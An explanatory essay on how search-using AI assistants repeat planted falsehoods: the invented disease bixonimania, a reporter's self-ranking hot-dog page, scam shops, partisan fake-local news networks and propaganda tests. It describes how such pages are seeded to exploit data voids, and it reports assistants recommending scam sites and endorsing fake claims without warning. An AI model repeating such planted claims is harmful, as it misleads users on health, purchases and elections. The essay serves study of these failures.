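A topic on which every page is false can test whether a model treats what it finds as true, because there is no accurate page for it to choose. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created such a topic in March 2024 by inventing bixonimania, an eye condition in which too much blue light supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids.

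A researcher and her team published two blog posts and two papers about a disease they had invented, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The papers appeared on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before other experts have reviewed them. At least one of the papers included the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

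Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* lists many of the other clues. "Mania" is a psychiatric term that no real eye condition would have in its name. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name roughly means "lying loser", worked at a non-existent university in a non-existent Californian city. He thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for her work aboard the USS Enterprise, and his funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation.

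In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and advised seeing an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity said it affected one person in 90,000. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the questions named the disease, but others mentioned only eyelid colour and blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how data passes through these systems, including through training. But developers rarely retrain a model within weeks, so most of the 2024 answers probably came from web search. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that the first paper did not appear until April 26, so some of the assistants may have seen only the blog posts and not the jokes in the papers.

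People made the same mistake with less excuse. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* recounts how three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. They described bixonimania as an emerging form of a real condition that darkens the skin around the eyes. The journal retracted their paper after an inquiry from Nature, which published a long report on the hoax in April 2026.

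By spring 2026, the assistants were doing better, though not consistently. Nature found that Perplexity still called bixonimania an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up or fringe. Straight Arrow News then asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore eyes, and none of them mentioned bixonimania. When asked about it directly, all three answered that it wasn't a real disease.

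The models may have improved, but by then the web also contained articles exposing the hoax. ChatGPT gave Hindustan Times a more encouraging answer about a month after Nature's report. It had apparently not found the exposé, but it didn't describe a disease. It didn't recognise the term and suggested a typo, internet slang or a joke.

A single planted case like this proves that assistants can repeat an absurd claim from a source that looks academic, but not how often they do or whether a more plausible fake would have spread further. Answering those questions requires testing many claims on many models. Omar and colleagues' study of false medical advice is much better suited to estimating a rate. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that the study used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

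### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed that one web page can be enough to get AI assistants to repeat a false claim. He spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

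Almost nobody searches for this topic, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, so Germain's page had little competition. The search therefore did nothing obviously wrong by returning it. The assistants' mistake was to repeat the ranking without a warning, even though its author had put himself at the top, an obvious conflict of interest.

A rival reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then published an article about a later contest that she had won, but Germain remained the champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he guesses that this was because several pages now carried his claim, including a BBC article in which he had explained that it was false. If he is right, the debunking helped the false claim persist, which would fit Schuster and colleagues' finding that models favour repeated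 text.

Companies have more to gain from this trick than reporters do. Germain found assistants repeating claims about a medical product from a fake study that the product's maker had put online. According to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026), the marketing agency Fractl tested models with a fictional company, and they recommended it in up to 100% of runs.

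### Fake shops

In September 2026, the company Podqi put five shopping questions about each of 151 brands to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the user. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

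The 718 sites that Podqi classed as risky, out of 4,437, included 367 that were inactive, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. An inactive site can't take anyone's money, but a scammer could later buy its address and open a fake shop there.

Podqi sells brand protection, so it benefits if companies worry about fake shops. It also chose the brands, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, and it used different AI models to classify the sites in its two rounds of tests, as Clubic's *Chatbots IA* notes. The percentages probably don't match the risk of ordinary online shopping.

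The test measures warnings separately from citations, which changes the comparison between assistants. ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site, and Perplexity in only 2%. A risky site appeared without a warning in about 6% of all ChatGPT's answers and nearly 15% of Perplexity's. Warnings did not always address the risky site itself. In one answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT explained that cheap copies were common on online marketplaces, then cited an inactive site called birkenstockonsales.com as a source.

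Questions about a brand's regional websites produced risky sites 16% of the time, the highest rate of any question. About 40 of the brands had no regional shop, so the search had no genuine site to return, and the assistant should have answered that the shop didn't exist.

Perplexity had the best sources in Vykopal and colleagues' audit and the worst in Podqi's. The tests were a year apart and covered very different sites, so an assistant that finds good pages about vaccines may still be poor at finding legitimate shoe shops. Scammers can also exploit a trusted brand after its official website is gone. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has an official website, but ChatGPT recommended scammers' copies of the site, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*.

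### Campaign sites that look like local news

A site can mislead readers about who runs it even if its articles are accurate. On September 25, 2026, Politico published an audit by analysts at NewsGuard, the ratings company, of how chatbots use partisan sites that look like local newspapers. The Politico and NewsGuard findings are therefore a single piece of evidence.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a test that gave seven chatbots 24 election prompts each, involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48% cited at least one of these sites. The rate ranged from 71% for ChatGPT to 29% for Grok. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In about 8% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

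Small differences between chatbots mean little because each was tested on only 24 prompts. Claude's 50% and Gemini's 42% are 12 answers and 10. NewsGuard also chose prompts that involved these sites, so we shouldn't expect half of all election answers to cite them. It has a commercial interest in the findings too, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

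The most convincing result is that the chatbots almost never gave warnings, but the audit doesn't show why. A chatbot might not know who owns a site, or it might know and not mention it. Ownership can be hard to discover. In Alaska, it took a local newspaper to report that a Republican-aligned group was behind one such site and American Independent Media was behind another.

NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that a security firm found 37 related websites, mostly promoting Democrats, all set up on the same day in September. Ten of them posed as local news outlets. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate for Congress. When NPR asked ChatGPT in October which candidates in his district cared about affordability, it put him at the top of its answer and cited the Beacon.

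NPR asked 37 questions about ten congressional races. ChatGPT cited the network of fake sites in 19 answers, and Gemini never did. Gemini's search may not have returned the sites, since Google's ordinary search didn't list them on its first page of results. Gemini also declined to answer seven of the questions. Without a record of what each chatbot's search returned, we can't tell whether Gemini identified the sites as fakes or never retrieved them.

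The operators had made the sites easy for AI systems to find. They let AI companies' software copy the pages, which many real newspapers block, and wrote many articles as questions and answers. The sites also covered political races that few others did. When NPR asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited one of the network's sites every time. Researchers call a topic with so little credible coverage a *data void*. Bixonimania and competitive hot-dog eating among journalists were extreme examples.

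NPR asked each question only once, and repeating the questions could have changed the counts. In Fractl's test, roughly half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice.

### When chatbots reject propaganda

Assistants do better with some false stories. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard gave six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true, such as a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

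NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, counting a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page uncritically repeated the false story. The chatbots failed less often, yet they cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search results listed them. This suggests that the chatbots sometimes identified propaganda in the pages they retrieved, rather than just retrieving better pages. For instance, ChatGPT noted that the figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media.

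The AI summaries above search results challenged false stories less often than the chatbots did, and failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries did fairly well, but Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time. So having a language model read the results doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in the answers where it failed. Those sources may have misled it, or there may have been fewer good pages about those stories, which would have made the questions harder and bad citations more likely. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same questions with the state-aligned pages removed.

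Some warnings also came too late in the answer to be much use. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. The objection is fair about how often users meet such stories, but less so about what happens when they do. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, up from 18% a year earlier. The NPR result looks better than this older figure, but the two tests used different questions and scoring, so they don't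 establish a trend.

Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, has found that chatbots usually give a better answer if he asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. This is one expert's experience, but Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models used track records more after a reminder. Chatbots may have some ability to judge sources that they don't use in a first answer.

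### Better evidence, chosen by someone else

Researchers can test more directly how much bad answers depend on search by changing what a model reads while keeping the claim the same. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises an experiment in which Matthew DeVerna and colleagues did this. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict which of six ratings each claim had received, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

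The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which averages the F1 measure over the six ratings so that rare ratings count as much as common ones. Without documents, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Step-by-step reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find anything useful.

The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave the models the most relevant ones for each claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best system's score went from 0.27 to 0.90. The researchers concluded that the main limitation is access to the right information, not how models reason about it.

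That is probably true for this task, but the task was easy. PolitiFact's articles explain how it reached its ratings, so a summary of the right article nearly gives the model the answer. The models showed they could find a verdict and report it accurately, but they didn't have to decide whether PolitiFact was more trustworthy than a propaganda site, because the database contained only PolitiFact.

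PolitiFact's journalists had already decided which documents and experts to believe about each claim, and the models relied on those decisions, much as a hospital's AI assistant relies on whoever compiled its medical index.

Curated evidence also helps only with the claims it covers. Suppose an assistant is right about 90% of the claims its database covers and 30% of the rest. If the database covers a quarter of the claims people ask about, the assistant will be right 45% of the time. Adding more articles would raise that figure, but fact-checkers need time to investigate a new rumour, and few will look into a city council race or a winter ferry timetable.
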